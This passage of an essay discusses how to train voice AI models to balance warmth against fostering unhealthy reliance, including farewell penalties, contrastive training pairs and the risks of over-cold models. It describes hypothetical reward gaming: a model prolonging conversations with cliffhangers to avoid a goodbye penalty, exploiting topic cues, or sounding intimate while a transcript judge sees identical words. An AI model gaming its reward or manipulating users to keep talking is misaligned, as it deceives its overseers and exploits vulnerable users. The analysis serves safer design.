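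OpenAI reported that after the October 2025 update, the model's accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and the emotional training may not have caused them, but they give some reason to check accuracy whenever a developer changes how a model handles feelings.

### Penalising replies that discourage leaving

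A developer could penalise clingy farewells by adding spoken goodbyes to the training prompts and giving the lowest score to any reply that tries to keep the user talking. Flourish's record in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues shows that an app can let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay, but nobody appears to have tested this scoring rule as a reward for a voice model.

The judge would have to score the sound as well as the words. A model could also avoid the penalty by prolonging conversations before anyone says goodbye. If every reply ends with a question or a cliffhanger, fewer conversations reach a goodbye and the penalty applies less often. The developer would need to score the turns before the farewell too.

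The model should also keep some callers on the line after they say goodbye. A caller whose goodbye suggests suicide needs help, and someone who has just reported a smell of gas may need one more instruction. A strict penalty for prolonging calls after a goodbye would teach the model to let both callers go.

### Adding pairs that deserve the same answer

ParaS2S's training never rewards giving two speakers the same answer. Adding pairs of requests that should get the same answer, such as a tired speaker and a cheerful one asking about the last train, would correct that.

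The mix matters because there are two lazy strategies. Suppose a reply that handles the voice correctly gets a 5. Always adapting to the voice averages 3 when adaptation isn't needed, and never adapting averages 3 when it is. With p as the share of pairs that call for different replies, the averages are:

always adapting = 5p + 3(1 − p)

never adapting = 3p + 5(1 − p)

With only contrastive pairs, always adapting scores a perfect 5. With an even mix (p = 0.5), both fixed strategies score 4, and only a model that can tell the cases apart scores 5.

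This method has not been tested in voice models, though Yao and colleagues' training against sycophancy similarly mixed hints the model should resist with corrections it should accept. A model could still score well in training by learning which topics go with which kind of pair, and then ignore a train passenger who is sobbing. If the judge scores only transcripts, a model could also say the same words to both speakers while sounding wounded or intimate with one of them.

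### When a model becomes too cold

Several of these changes reduce the reward a model gets for warmth, and current tests would barely detect the harm if a developer reduced it too far. OpenAI's October 2025 tests mainly measure whether a reply avoids disallowed content, so a model that answers a lonely caller with a flat "I'm an AI and can't be your friend" would probably pass.

A system that becomes colder whenever it suspects reliance would mostly do so with people who aren't overly attached. If 0.15% of users are overly attached and a detector correctly classifies 99% of people in each group, it flags about 150 attached users in every 100,000, along with about 1,000 others. OpenAI's new voice system can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message and, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. These measures may be right in an emergency, but a false alarm could cut off someone who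 is crying and only wants to talk.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer model, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, it announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal from ChatGPT, about two weeks in advance. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, though at ChatGPT's scale that is still a large number of people.

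*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) examined a similar case. After the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, users felt their companion had lost its identity, and those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn it.

Such reactions are good evidence that suddenly withdrawing warmth hurts people, but not that the warmth was good for them, since someone who depends on a product will also protest when it changes. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues' participants, who had never had a warm version to lose, rated cold models as more engaging over time. Launching a voice with moderate warmth is probably kinder than launching a very warm one and toning it down later.

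OpenAI has continued to adjust the balance in text. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded". Users can also set ChatGPT's warmth. For speech, a reliance test could include both distressed callers who need comfort and attached callers who need encouragement to see other people. If raters listened to the replies and marked down both coldness and clinginess, a model couldn't pass by using the same tone with everyone.
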